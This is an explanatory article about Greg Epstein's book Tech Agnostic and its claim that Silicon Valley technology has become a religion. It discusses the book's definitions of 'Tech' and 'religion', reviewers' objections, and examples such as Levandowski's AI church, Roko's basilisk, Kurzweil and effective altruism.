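# Greg Epstein's Tech Agnostic: the argument that technology has become the world's most powerful religion

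## What does Tech Agnostic argue?

*Tech Agnostic* (2024) is a book about the culture and beliefs of Silicon Valley by Greg M. Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Epstein argues that technology has become the world's most powerful religion, with its own doctrines, rituals, hierarchies and visions of the apocalypse, and that people should reform it rather than abandon it. Epstein does not believe in God, and as a humanist chaplain he does for atheists and agnostics roughly what a priest or rabbi does for believers, counseling them on how to live and bringing them together.

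### From a secular congregation to the thesis

Epstein trained for five years as a secular humanist rabbi, as he recalls in *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?*, an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. He became Harvard's humanist chaplain in 2005 and wrote a bestseller, *Good Without God*, about what nonreligious people believe. In 2019–20 he was the first "ethicist in residence" at the technology news site TechCrunch, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society.

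Epstein's largest project was the Humanist Hub, a congregation without a god that he built at Harvard for "atheists, agnostics, and allies". It raised millions of dollars from thousands of donors and held more than a thousand events for a membership in the hundreds. It ended after about a decade, in the year Epstein accepted MIT's invitation to serve there as well.

Epstein has given two accounts of how that ending led him to his subject. In the Nautilus essay, he remembers doubting whether a congregation was still worth his energy, and noticing that his description of its purpose, helping people build community, matched the mission statement Facebook had adopted in 2017. When MIT's invitation came in 2018, it occurred to him that Silicon Valley had overtaken religion as the largest influence on how people understand being human. In the book's introduction, he writes that a few hundred people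 can hardly build an alternative to religious life when trillions of dollars have gone into technological ones. Investors presumably wanted returns rather than a replacement for churches, but Epstein's argument requires only that the products came to serve some of the same purposes.

### The comparison with Constantine

The book opens in October 312 CE in northern Rome, where the general Constantine is about to fight Maxentius, his co-emperor and brother-in-law. Epstein follows the account of Eusebius, a fourth-century historian of Christianity. Constantine decided that he needed more help than his troops could give. Earlier emperors had trusted in many gods and come to bad ends, so he looked for a god who might help him. He had his men paint a Christian symbol on their shields. Maxentius drowned in the Tiber, and Constantine's eventual conversion set Christianity on course to become a dominant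 faith. Epstein tells the story in startup language, saying that the old gods had "underperformed" and calling the shields a "rebrand" and the new faith a "pivot".

Epstein compares Tech with early Christianity mainly on speed and scale. He suggests that without Constantine, Christianity might have stayed a minor Mediterranean cult with perhaps ten to twenty million followers. Tech also began small, as a garage project for dropouts, and within a generation became what he calls the driving force of civilization. He also compares people's reasons for taking up a faith. Constantine chose his god for what that god could do for him, and Epstein told Publishers Weekly that Tech, too, is a religion with "operational power".

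The historical parallel is loose. Constantine could put an empire behind his conversion to Christianity, but the introduction names no modern convert who did the same for Silicon Valley. Billions of customers bought their devices individually. The story shows how far a small movement can spread, but it doesn't explain how technology spread.

### What he means by "Tech"

Epstein thinks it is absurd to call tech an industry, as most people would, because every industry now runs on technology. He asked Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, how big tech is. Furman replied that one could calculate technology companies' share of national output or of the stock market, but that neither figure would include the technology that General Motors, J. P. Morgan and the corner store use every day. He advised Epstein to skip the number and rely on the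 historian of technology Mar Hicks, who had told Epstein that tech has taken over nearly every aspect of life. Furman said this "seems true". It probably is, but it doesn't show that tech is a religion, since electricity is also everywhere and few people would call it one.

Epstein's argument depends on a distinction between "technology" and "Tech". Technology is as old as humanity and includes midwifery, fire, aqueducts and aspirin. Tech is a recent offshoot, the culture, companies, products and beliefs that grew up around personal computing. Epstein reproduces a chart of word use in Google's scanned books, which shows that "tech" was rare until the 1980s and then rose steeply. He also notes that English has "technologies" but no "techs", and concludes, in the manner of a creed, "Tech is one." He lists its articles of faith: that digital communication can connect every human being to every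 other, that all facts can become available to all people, that someone or something should watch everyone at every moment, and that engineers can build machines powerful enough to become new gods. He treats AI as interchangeable with Tech for most purposes.

The distinction weakens his answer to a frequent complaint from the people he interviewed, that the real religion is capitalism. In the introduction he replies that technology came first. This is true of technology in the broad sense, which includes spears and aqueducts, but Tech in his narrow sense is centuries younger than capitalism. He gives an answer that fits his thesis better in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024). He grants that he is partly describing capitalism, but says tech has swallowed it, so that all capitalism is now tech capitalism.

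### What he means by "religion"

Epstein's working definition of religion is the combination of institutions, cultures, identities, rituals, values and beliefs that people use to bind themselves together and to find meaning in a world that may seem to have none. This doesn't require a god. To be fair to believers, he adds a definition from the Catholic theologian John Haught, who describes religions as the main ways people have sought reassurance about fate, death and guilt, especially through contact with another, infinite dimension of reality. Epstein suggests that the internet can also carry people off to a seemingly infinite dimension. He makes this comparison too quickly, because Haught was describing a reality that believers take to be ultimate, and a person lost in a video feed need not believe that about the feed.

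He also uses the word in a deliberately Christian-centered sense. He explains that Christians created the modern concept and applied it to other traditions in a way that made their own faith look like the norm. Hinduism and Buddhism did not begin as "religions." Epstein keeps the slanted concept because he wants readers to see how much power Christianity gained by serving as the model. But someone who looks for heaven, hell, prophets and an apocalypse will tend to find the parts of Tech that resemble Christianity. Epstein doesn't claim to have a neutral test. He told the book newsletter Shelf Awareness in *Greg M. Epstein* (2024) that his former teacher Robert Sharf, a scholar of Buddhism at Berkeley, persuaded him that none exists. He jokingly answers "Yes" to the question of whether he means "religion" literally or as a metaphor.

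Much of Epstein's evidence comes from people's habits. He writes that technology now shapes people's thoughts, hopes, fears and relationships much as religions once did, and largely in the interests of enormous corporations. Many people look at their phones when they get out of bed, as an observant Jew would pray, and go on to check them hundreds of times a day. Epstein includes himself among them. In one week of writing, he opened his phone 532 times and sent his wife 73 text messages, most of them while both were at home. He concedes that sports teams and sneakers have worshippers too, but argues that these cults reach few people or affect only a small part of life, whereas Tech reaches billions of people almost every minute. In the Shelf Awareness interview he went further and said, without offering a way to measure it, that tech now has more influence than all the world's other religions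 combined.

### Earlier writers, and what is new

Epstein acknowledges that others had the idea first, in what he calls its first wave, in the 1990s. The critic Neil Postman argued in *Technopoly* (1992) that Americans had largely replaced religion with faith in technology, looking to it for answers to the whole problem of being human as well as to particular problems. Epstein also adopts Postman's qualification that planes fly and penicillin cures, while prayer often does nothing tangible. The historian David Nye, in *American Technological Sublime* (1994), described the awe and terror that Americans felt before bridges, skyscrapers, the atomic bomb and the Apollo rockets. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), another historian, David Noble, traced the drive to invent to the religious longing for perfection. He hoped that people would give up such otherworldly dreams, but Epstein says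 they did not.

Two other works from 1997 applied the idea to artificial life and AI. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute among scientists trying to create artificial life in computers. Nearly all were nonreligious, but many thought of themselves as gods of their simulated worlds, and one said science played the role of religion in his life. The theologians Harvey Cox and Anne Foerst examined a prediction by Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory, that people would soon create a computerized form of life as superior to humans as humans are to lifeless chemistry. They classed such talk as eschatology, the branch of theology that deals with the last things. When Epstein spoke to Foerst in 2022, she did not dispute that tech is a religion, only that it is "a particularly satisfying" one.

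Epstein claims to differ from his predecessors by focusing on the Tech of the past few decades, rather than technology in general, and by arguing that its influence on people is greater. Nye described Americans going to look at a dam or a rocket, whereas Epstein writes about devices that people carry in their pockets and, in his view, have almost merged with. The comparison between technology and religion was already familiar by 1997, so his originality rests on the claim that Tech has become the most powerful religion.

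### Why people believe

Epstein traces faith in Tech to two fears, one of which is the fear of worthlessness. In 2019, on his way home from an MIT conference on the future of work, he saw a subway card reader flash "Not Enough Value" and for a split second took it as a verdict on himself. To explain this fear, he draws on *The Drama of the Gifted Child* by the psychotherapist Alice Miller. In her account, a child whose parents praise them for being clever or for winning concludes that love depends on being outstanding, and as an adult keeps trying to outwork, outearn and outshine everyone else. Epstein was such a child, and his father seems to have died believing himself a failure. He extends the pattern to a whole society devoted to transcending whatever people currently are, because that is never enough. He writes that this fear of lacking intrinsic worth is much of the reason behind tech's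 theology. He contrasts it with the birth of his son in 2016, when he found that he loved someone who had not yet achieved anything.

*Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article Epstein adapted from the book, emphasizes the fear of death. Human life is short and depends on forces nobody controls, so people imagine greater powers that take an interest in them. Religious people find comfort in their traditional stories. Nonreligious people also want to escape into what the psychologist Ernest Becker called the "denial of death". Wanting only money or fame is not ennobling, so some of them choose a story bigger than any ancient religion's.

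Fear of death would help explain technologists' promises of immortality, and fear of worthlessness would help explain their constant striving for greatness. Neither fear is unique to technologists, since everyone faces death and people in other fields, such as surgeons and violinists, also grow up with demanding parents. Epstein partly explains why technologists respond differently by observing that fortunate people have more freedom to choose how they cope with life's hardships. His account remains an interpretation, drawn from his own history and his work as a chaplain.

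### The three parts of the book

Part I deals with beliefs. In the chapter "Tech Theology," Epstein asks what a theology is and takes up the objection about capitalism. He also proposes symbols for the faith. He told Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press in *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse* (2024) that the ever-rising "hockey stick" graph and the invisible hand of the market are to Tech what the crucifix is to Christianity. The chapter "Doctrine" covers more specific beliefs. Epstein explained to the Center for Humane Technology that a theology is a religion's grand narrative, and doctrines are the particular beliefs that go with it, such as heaven and hell.

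Epstein compares several ideas from debates about AI to religious ones. He likens artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to a god. He likens the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and transforms human life, to a rapture. Longtermism is the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and Epstein likens the distant future that longtermists envision to a heaven. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and he likens the extinction that some effective altruists fear to a hell.

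Part II is about practices, which Epstein considers more important than beliefs in any religion. "Hierarchies and Castes, or, Utopia for White Men" is about who benefits. The journalist Preston Gralla's *Book Review* for the Arts Fuse reports the chapter's figures: more than 83 percent of tech executives are white, 80 percent are men, and white men hold 93 percent of venture capital dollars. "Ritual" is about repeated daily behavior, especially phone use. Epstein draws on his own internet addiction in this part, according to Goodwin's review (2024). For "Apocalypse(s)" he went to Detroit, where the privacy researcher Chris Gilliard showed him a city monitored by thousands of cameras. Epstein told Hendrix that Gilliard thinks the tech apocalypse has already arrived and is "just unevenly distributed".

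Part III, "Beloved Community, or, the Reformation", turns to the people Epstein admires. "Apostates and Heretics" is about critics who are neither complete enemies of technology nor its allies. "Humanists" describes people who do not believe in the tech religion but feel they share its fate. He models the category on a definition he learned in his rabbinical training, that a Jew is someone who talks about Jewish history and says "we". In "The Congregation" he tells the story of a technological congregation he came across during his research. The book ends with a short manifesto for tech agnostics.

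### Why only an agnostic

Epstein calls himself a professional atheist about gods and "merely an agnostic" about Tech. He has made up his mind about traditional gods, but Tech's promises are many and mostly about the future, and some of its products already work. He told Hendrix that he does not know which tech prophecies will come true. He therefore uses technology but withholds faith in its larger promises until someone shows them to be true. His late teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, used to make a similar distinction, joking that he had always said there was no God but never that there wouldn't be one in the future.

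Epstein told Publishers Weekly that he used to think an agnostic was someone who can't decide. The writer Lesley Hazleton changed his mind by arguing that there is joy in admitting that not everything is knowable. Graeff (2025), in *Tech Agnostic book review*, gave the book three stars out of five and said he had learned nothing new about tech's ethical pitfalls, but the case for agnosticism persuaded him to accept the label for himself, as a choice "rather than a cop out".

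### Since publication

The book won a 2024 Porchlight business book award in the big ideas and new perspectives category. In December 2025, the Berkman Klein Center introduced Epstein as a new affiliate in *Aparna Balagopalan & Greg M. Epstein Q&A* (2025). In it, he said he wanted to deepen the conversation inside tech circles and talk more with religious and secular communities about how far AI is moving into religion's territory.

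Epstein's main follow-up to the book is a series of dialogues with religious, spiritual and ethical leaders about Silicon Valley's role in people's lives, supported by the philanthropic Omidyar Network. The project is based on the assumption that people can make useful technology without making it an object of worship. Epstein's Berkman Klein Center profile gives fall 2025 as the starting date but lists no participants or results. He also has a role at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which focuses on media and politics. According to the center's page *Greg M. Epstein*, he plans to work there with academics, journalists and people in popular culture to encourage critical thinking and interfaith dialogue about AI.

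## Is technology really a religion, and does it need a reformation?

Epstein expanded on his joking "Yes" when Hendrix interviewed him. He said Tech is both literally and metaphorically a religion, but not literally in the way that Way of the Future is. The self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski filed federal paperwork for that church, which was for worshipping AI. Epstein invited listeners to look at Tech as a religion and see what they noticed. He argued that if a new faith of the traditional kind had won over a billion people in a generation and had them at its altars all day, everyone would know to be critical of it, but people treat technology's influence as normal because they associate it with science and progress.

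That argument is a good reason to compare Tech to a religion, but it requires only a resemblance. The book's subtitle makes a much stronger claim. Calling Tech the world's most powerful religion ranks it above Christianity and Islam, which is possible only if Tech really is a religion in some sense. Whether it is depends on the definition of religion.

### Two kinds of definition

Religion can be defined functionally, by what it does for people, such as giving them meaning or community, or substantively, by what its followers believe, such as that gods exist. Epstein's working definition is functional because it is about binding people together and finding meaning. Haught's mixes the two because seeking reassurance about death is a function, while contact with an infinite dimension of reality involves a belief about what exists.

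In the book's introduction, Epstein recalls "occasionally bitter" arguments with the prominent atheist writers Richard Dawkins, Sam Harris and Christopher Hitchens, in which he maintained that religions are much more than mass delusions about a god in the sky. He writes that the supernatural is optional for many devout people. Defining religion strictly as belief in a god would also exclude some forms of Buddhism.

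The thesis depends heavily on how religion is defined. There is a fair case for calling Tech a religion under a functional definition, because it gives many people company, an identity, daily habits and a story about where humanity is going. The case is very weak under a substantive definition, because most people who own a phone believe nothing about it that resembles belief in a god.

Functional definitions of religion are too broad. Fans of the University of Texas football team have a stadium, colors, songs and a loyalty that parents teach their children. When Epstein asked people for other analogies to religion, they suggested veganism, Harry Potter, elk hunting and South Indian cinema, among others. He answers, as he does with sneakers, that Tech is far larger. In *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, his summary of the book, he says that Silicon Valley would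 now be the biggest religion in the world by size and scope.

Technology's size shows its influence but doesn't make it a religion. A sect with forty members is a religion, and the banking system isn't one, although hardly anyone can avoid it. Epstein also counts customers as believers, though he concedes in the introduction that Tech may not yet have billions of devoted adherents "in the most formal of senses".

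Nationalism is a harder case for Epstein than football. It has anthems, flags, holidays, founding stories and memorials to the dead, and millions of people have died for it. It reaches almost everyone and affects schooling, law and war, so he can't dismiss it as a minor cult. He needs to either accept nationalism as a serious rival to Tech for the title of most powerful religion or explain what it lacks that Tech has.

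Epstein gave a better answer to the football example in his interview with the Center for Humane Technology, where he said that a religion must have a theology. Football has plenty of ritual but no account of human destiny. Nationalism often has one, so it would still count as a religion. If a theology is required, it also matters who in Tech believes it.

### Users and builders

The book combines two claims, that users behave like worshippers and that builders hold religious beliefs. Either could be true without the other. Epstein counts users to reach billions of followers, but he takes most of the theology from the builders. A teenager who looks at a phone 150 times a day, the minimum average Epstein gives, may never have heard of the singularity.

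Churches also have learned clergy and inattentive congregations, but both know which church they belong to, whereas most of tech's congregation doesn't know it is one. Ashby, in the abstract of a 2026 journal review, accepts this and describes a religion that most people join in "without ever realizing it". A religion can shape people who don't notice its influence, as Christianity shapes the calendar of many atheists, but being influenced by a religion isn't the same as being devoted to it.

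In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Epstein had to defend his comparison between phones and worship to Daniel Barcay and Aza Raskin. He had described the phone as an altar to which people genuflect a couple of hundred times a day. Barcay objected that the mental state "couldn't be more different", since the phone pulls him out of contemplation and into compulsive clicking. Epstein replied that people are often trying to dissociate in both cases. He said daily life sets off the same stress response as a bear would, but people can't punch their problems or run away from them, so they look for an escape, which either prayer or scrolling through bad news can provide.

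Raskin was still not convinced, because he thought phone use was a compulsion and not a ritual, although he granted that people can also use religious rituals compulsively. He thought the analogy worked, with some strain, only in what he called a functionalist sense, because people who scroll through a feed rely on something outside themselves to find meaning and understand the world. Epstein responded by talking about technologists rather than users, and did not return to ritual. He said it was no accident that technologists talk so much about gods, or that their visions of the future resemble heaven and hell.

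Dissociation doesn't make phone use comparable to prayer. If it did, drinking whiskey and reading detective novels would be rituals too. A good deal of prayer, such as confession or giving thanks, also asks people to pay attention to their lives. Another difference is that a believer who falls short usually feels guilty about praying too little, while a phone user is more likely to feel guilty about looking too much. Epstein, who writes about his own internet addiction, has the second kind of guilt.

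Raskin's version is stronger. If a feed selects what people see, its designers affect what they think is important, whether or not anyone worships anything. But newspapers and schools have the same kind of influence, and one can worry about it without calling it religious. Barcay suggested another link between the two groups, that people have moved their hopes to technology as they lost faith in churches and democratic institutions. If he is right, many users would be believers after all. Surveys could check this, but the introduction relies on habits and cites no survey of what users hope for.

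### Is capitalism the real religion?

Tech in Epstein's narrow sense is younger than capitalism, so his case that Tech, not capitalism, is the dominant religion rests on the claim that Tech has absorbed capitalism. He put this most bluntly in The Ink's *Tech is a religion. It needs a reformation* (2024), where he admitted that "we're just looking at capitalism" and called Tech a sect of capitalism that had swallowed the rest of it. He said he began the book with Constantine because Christianity was also one small cult among many before it became a world power.

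Epstein's main argument that technology has taken over capitalism is that capitalism no longer exists without it. But every large company also depends on accountants, and that doesn't mean accountancy has taken over capitalism. He would need to show that Tech's beliefs now govern how businesses behave. The symbols he proposes for the faith suggest instead that capitalism has taken over tech, since the hockey stick graph is a picture of growth and the invisible hand is Adam Smith's phrase about markets. Barcay's experience suggests the same. He went back to his university every year to give talks, and around 2011 or 2012 he saw a science-fiction faith in a beautiful future give way to a business ideology of giving people whatever they want.

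Epstein also argues that Tech differs from an ordinary industry because its moral messages are integral to what it sells. His examples include Google's "don't be evil" and Mark Zuckerberg's promise that a connected future would give everyone a voice. In a 2025 review, *Technology will never be a god*, Barbour, an associate professor at Western Sydney University, replies that capitalism has always been presented as a moral project. In the 18th century, defenders of *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, claimed that trade would turn unruly passions into rational interests. Barbour reads even the invisible hand as a secular version of divine Providence.

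If Barbour is right, lofty language doesn't set Tech apart from earlier business. The comparison with religion would still hold, but it would apply to capitalism as a whole, with Tech as the latest denomination. Epstein more or less accepted this when he spoke to The Ink, but it would mean that his subtitle should call capitalism, rather than technology, the world's most powerful religion.

Gralla says more bluntly that tech is not a religion but "a hard-nosed business". Something can be both, since even the medieval church collected rents. The better description is the one that explains more, and one of the book's best examples, as Gralla retells it, supports the business description. Before the personal computer, most coders were women, because employers saw coding as something like secretarial work and paid accordingly. Once the industry began producing multimillionaires, men took over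 the jobs. "Tech's religion required it," Gralla writes, but money and status would explain the change just as well in an industry with no theology.

### What reviewers made of the comparison

Barbour grants that the idea is a useful aid to thinking, but finds that it becomes forced. He thinks Epstein reaches for every connection he can find between technology and religion, and that the central argument gives way to "a string of possible affinities". The trade magazine Kirkus Reviews similarly judged the case "not really persuasive", with many tenuous connections and some distracting detours, though it found the ideas interesting and welcomed the call to put screens aside for real human contact.

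Parallels between technology and religion are easy to find. The introduction puns on "fulfillment", which means both spiritual satisfaction and the delivery of an Amazon package. Epstein also told Hendrix that people should hear an echo of the biblical "be fruitful and multiply" in "abundance is our birthright", a line from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Such parallels can be found for almost any subject. A comparison is useful when it helps people notice something they would otherwise have missed.

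Graeff, who studies technology as culture, gives the best argument for comparing technology to a religion. Scholars like him usually describe technology in terms of social systems or culture, and he thinks they often overlook belief. In his account, people with irrational hopes for technology hold complex systems of values that outlive whoever started them, and have not simply fallen for hucksters. If so, exposing one dishonest promoter would do little to weaken the faith. Graeff still thought an essay could have made the book's main argument.

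The most favorable reviews come from people who can use the framework in their own work. Goodwin, writing in the church magazine Presbyterian Outlook, considers the account of theology and doctrine the book's most substantial part and of particular interest to church leaders. He argues that a religious veneer gives tech permission to exploit people who are already marginalized. Ashby, writing in a journal published by Virginia Tech, goes further than any other reviewer and describes a system that works like a religion "in every meaningful sense of the word". Ashby sees the same religious patterns in how schools adopt technology, and says these decisions affect whether technology teachers can do their jobs. Schools are a promising place to test the idea, because a district that bought devices on faith can later check whether they helped.

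### The proposed reformation

The manifesto in the book's conclusion, "Tech Agnosticism is a Humanism", follows from the diagnosis. Hendrix read several of its points aloud in his interview. Epstein wants people to flatten tech's hierarchies, which means recognizing them as the product of a religious ideology. He also wants them to rethink their own tech rituals and honor the "apostates, heretics and Cassandras". He argues that humanists, spiritual practitioners and others with the courage to build an alternative should shape the tech culture of the future.

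Epstein told Hendrix that most of the people he found wisest on these questions were women, people of color or both. He thinks people the tech world has marginalized can more easily see how to resist it. Besides Chris Gilliard, he named the law professor Veena Dubal, Kate O'Neill, who goes by "the Tech Humanist", and Payton Croskey, a Princeton graduate in African American studies and computer science. *A Sermon Without a Congregation* (Pinto, 2026) identifies Epstein's models for reform in the book as Martin Luther King Jr. and the group Rabbis for Human Rights, who believed in their institutions and pushed hard to change them from within.

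In practice, an agnostic about technology asks what a promised technology would add to the tools people already have. The clearest example comes from Publishers Weekly's interview with Epstein, *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology*. Asked about Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's $100 million pledge for AI solutions to climate change, Epstein repeated a point he had heard from the climate policy scholar Leah Stokes, that people already know how to eliminate 75 percent of emissions and don't need to wait for a magic solution.

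Epstein wants to reform Tech rather than abolish it, and writes in the introduction that he doesn't know what could replace it. He told Hendrix that religions can change without disappearing, and that millions of good people belong to traditions they hold in a reformed, nonfundamentalist way. But in his summary of the book he says that technology belongs in the toolbox and should be "nothing more" than a tool. That would end the religion rather than reform it, because people who saw their devices as mere tools would no longer worship them.

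Gralla's main complaint is that Epstein's remedies are "bland, vague, and toothless". Epstein wants flatter hierarchies but doesn't explain how to get them, and he urges readers to "be a human in a tech-first world". This reminds Gralla of Catholics in the 1960s who thought playing guitars at mass could help reform the church. The guitars did nothing to get women into the priesthood or stop the church from protecting abusive priests. Gralla wants strict regulation and aggressive prosecutors instead.

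In an interview with Hendrix, Epstein also called for "real guardrails", real regulations and a "real breaking up" of the biggest powers, though he didn't say which companies he would break up or under what law. So the charge is a fair criticism of the manifesto but not of everything Epstein thinks.

The omission matters because private doubt has little effect on much of what Epstein criticizes. A Detroit resident who has no faith in surveillance still walks past the cameras. The best defense of the manifesto is that laws need public support, and people who think a technology is inevitable won't demand limits on it. Pinto, who otherwise agrees with Gralla about the remedies, thinks refusing to see technology as inevitable is one of the most useful habits available. Goodwin similarly grants that the manifesto may seem insufficient to some, but says Epstein may be a 21st-century Martin Luther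 if the alternative is resignation and indifference. Penguin Random House quotes the line about Luther on its page for the book but leaves out the condition.

Luther's Reformation is an awkward model for careful change. Pinto points out that it lasted more than a century, reorganized European politics and led to wars that killed millions, and that nobody could control it once it had begun. Some of the people Epstein admires want something other than reform. Croskey calls for an "augmented undercommons", a parallel place for people who refuse to live under technological surveillance. Pinto calls this secession. Epstein presents the idea as hopeful, although his introduction says there is no longer any realistic way to opt out.

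## What does the book say about AGI leaders and effective altruism?

Epstein gives examples of religious belief among people who build, fund and theorize about technology. They range from a man who registered a church for AI to executives whose phrases only sound biblical.

### Levandowski's church and Mormon transhumanism

Levandowski set up Way of the Future in 2015, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Solon (2017) reported in the Guardian that its mission was to bring about and worship "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Levandowski told Wired that he didn't mean a god who makes lightning or hurricanes, but he asked what else people would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He dissolved the church at the end of 2020. A court sentenced him that same year to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from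 Google, and Donald Trump pardoned him a few weeks after the church closed. The church's $175,172 went to the NAACP's legal defense fund, Business Insider reported. In November 2023 Levandowski announced that the church was back with "a couple thousand people", though Gizmodo found the new message "a little less mystical".

This is a religion under any definition, but a very small one, even by Levandowski's own count. Epstein says Levandowski expects the AI god to be angry with people who were slow to worship it, but the statements Epstein quotes are friendlier. In 2023 Levandowski spoke of things that know everything and might "help us and guide us".

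Lincoln Cannon is the leading theologian of Mormon transhumanism, which combines the Mormon faith with the hope that technology will carry people beyond the limits of the human body. When Epstein asked him about the Christian resurrection of the dead and the singularity, Cannon replied, "In my mind they're the same thing." He also runs a health supplement company and thinks its products help him and his customers merge with technology. When they spoke, Cannon was 48, the age at which his father died of cancer. Epstein, who also lost his father to cancer, sympathized with him.

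Epstein uses Cannon to show skeptics that a sane person can worship both God and technology and consider them the same thing. Cannon is such a person, but he was already a Mormon and fitted the singularity into his faith. Mormons traditionally believe that people can become like God, which is easy to reconcile with transhumanism. Cannon's case shows an old faith absorbing Tech, whereas Epstein argues that Tech has overtaken the old faiths.

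### Roko's Basilisk

Epstein's example of a tech hell comes from LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. A user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so to make people in the past hurry, it resolves to torture anyone who knew it might one day exist and didn't help build it. The threat can only influence people who have heard of it, so reading about the idea puts a person in danger. The idea is therefore called Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

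The obvious objection is that the machine would gain nothing by carrying out the threat, because torturing people after it exists can't make it exist any earlier. Roko's argument depends on an unusual theory of rational choice, in which the machine sticks to a policy because people in the past could have predicted that it would.

Epstein describes the basilisk as AI hell, "right down to the need to convert every nonbeliever on earth". But people who took the basilisk seriously had a reason to keep quiet about it, unlike missionaries, who want everyone to hear about hell. LessWrong's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the subject, saying the discussion had psychologically damaged some readers.

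Epstein also says the basilisk has a larger and more influential community of believers than Levandowski's church, but he doesn't say how many people believe in it. The ban shows that it upset some readers, and Axios attributes the fear to only "a few in the AI community". Epstein dates the post to 2011, but Roko published it in July 2010.

### Kurzweil and the end of death

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines and live indefinitely. Epstein compares this to eternal life, and he compares the singularity, which is supposed to make it possible, to the rapture. Epstein estimates that Kurzweil takes a couple of hundred pills a day in the hope of surviving until then. Kurzweil told him that the singularity would make life meaningful. Epstein asked whether that contradicted thousands of years of religion and philosophy, since it implied that life had not been meaningful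 before. Kurzweil thought about it and conceded that perhaps it had been "somewhat meaningful".

Epstein told Hendrix that Kurzweil always keeps the great event just far enough away that nobody can measure his progress, ten or twenty years off but "never next month". This is unfair, because Kurzweil has consistently predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045 since his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The first date is now about three years away. A firm date lets other people find out whether a prediction was wrong, though it doesn't make the prediction scientific. The followers of the preacher William Miller also had a firm date, expecting Christ on October 22, 1844.

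Epstein applied the comparison with the rapture to his host's own views in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Tech is Our New Religion And It Needs Reformation* (2024). The host, Jon Krohn, said that AI would probably surpass people gradually within his lifetime, and that he hoped it would be good for most people or even everyone. He admitted that he might be thinking of the singularity as a religious event, because it is so hard to predict what comes after it. Epstein told him that he had described a "slow-moving, multi-stage rapture" in which the good rise and the undeserving do not. Krohn had said nothing about who deserved what. Epstein acknowledged that he was paraphrasing loosely to make a point, but the judgment he added is what distinguishes a rapture from other large changes.

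### Manifestos and slogans

By Epstein's count, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote "we believe" 113 times in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It reads like a creed, and Andreessen must have intended that. He calls the "techno-capital machine" liberating for the human soul, and describes any death that a delayed AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". Epstein takes this as a threat of damnation for people who stand in the way. Epstein misreads the manifesto when he writes that investors like Andreessen call themselves the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The manifesto gives that title to other people, including Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

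Elon Musk wrote in 2021 that he was accumulating resources to make life multiplanetary and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Epstein compares this to leading people to a promised land. Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey borrowed Musk's phrase when he backed the company's sale to Musk in 2022. In the introduction, Epstein writes that Dorsey announced that technology is on this mission, but the tweet in Epstein's notes reads "Elon is the singular solution I trust." Dorsey was putting his faith in one man, which is more like religion than Epstein's paraphrase.

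Sam Altman's "abundance is our birthright" is the weakest of these cases as theology, and Epstein makes more of its context. Altman called his company's creations miraculous while sitting in Harvard's Memorial Church, and he was seeking trillions of dollars for data centers. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Epstein compared such appeals to the prosperity gospel, in which a preacher teaches that God wants everyone to be rich and that the best way to become rich is to give the preacher your money. The comparison is useful because it raises the practical question of who will own the abundance, though an investor could ask that without the religious comparison.

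Epstein gives many more examples. Avi Schiffmann sells a pendant that listens to its wearer all day, and compares talking to it to talking to God. The Bitcoin promoter Michael Saylor posts lines such as "Bitcoin is truth". Saylor's posts made Epstein wonder whether he was overdoing the religion metaphor, so he called Steven Hassan, an authority on cults, who thought that much of Silicon Valley was grandiose and useful for manipulating people. Hassan knows about manipulation, but his expertise in cults probably makes him more likely to see them.

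### The case against effective altruism

Epstein told the Super Data Science Podcast that effective altruism seems to him like a modern faith in data, whose followers expect to learn from data exactly how to live and donate. He once asked the leaders of Harvard's effective altruism group about their beliefs and found that at most one was religious in the traditional sense. He compared Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire now in prison for fraud, to a Jesus who was also the movement's biggest funder, and the philosopher William MacAskill to Paul. He also said the movement had bought a castle, which he believed was in Scotland, but the building is Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford.

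The joke's comparison to the crucifixion doesn't fit what happened next. Christians didn't apologize for Jesus afterward, but effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud, according to the writer Ozy Brennan in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

Epstein told Hendrix that religions talk about heaven and hell partly because such claims get people to act. People are afraid to bet their lives that the claims are false, so they support theologies they would otherwise criticize. He thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe plays the part of hell in effective altruism. If someone says that humanity is on the precipice and that only they can help it step back, he asks, "why shouldn't I follow them wherever they want to lead me?" The word "precipice" alludes to *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future.

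According to Epstein's introduction, effective altruists and their billionaire funders say that AI poses "no less than a 10 percent risk" of killing every human being within a century. He cites a May 2023 page from 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organization. Ord's well-known estimate is also one in ten over the next century, but it is for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, which includes a permanent collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia as well as extinction. It was also a best guess, not the minimum that "no less than" implies.

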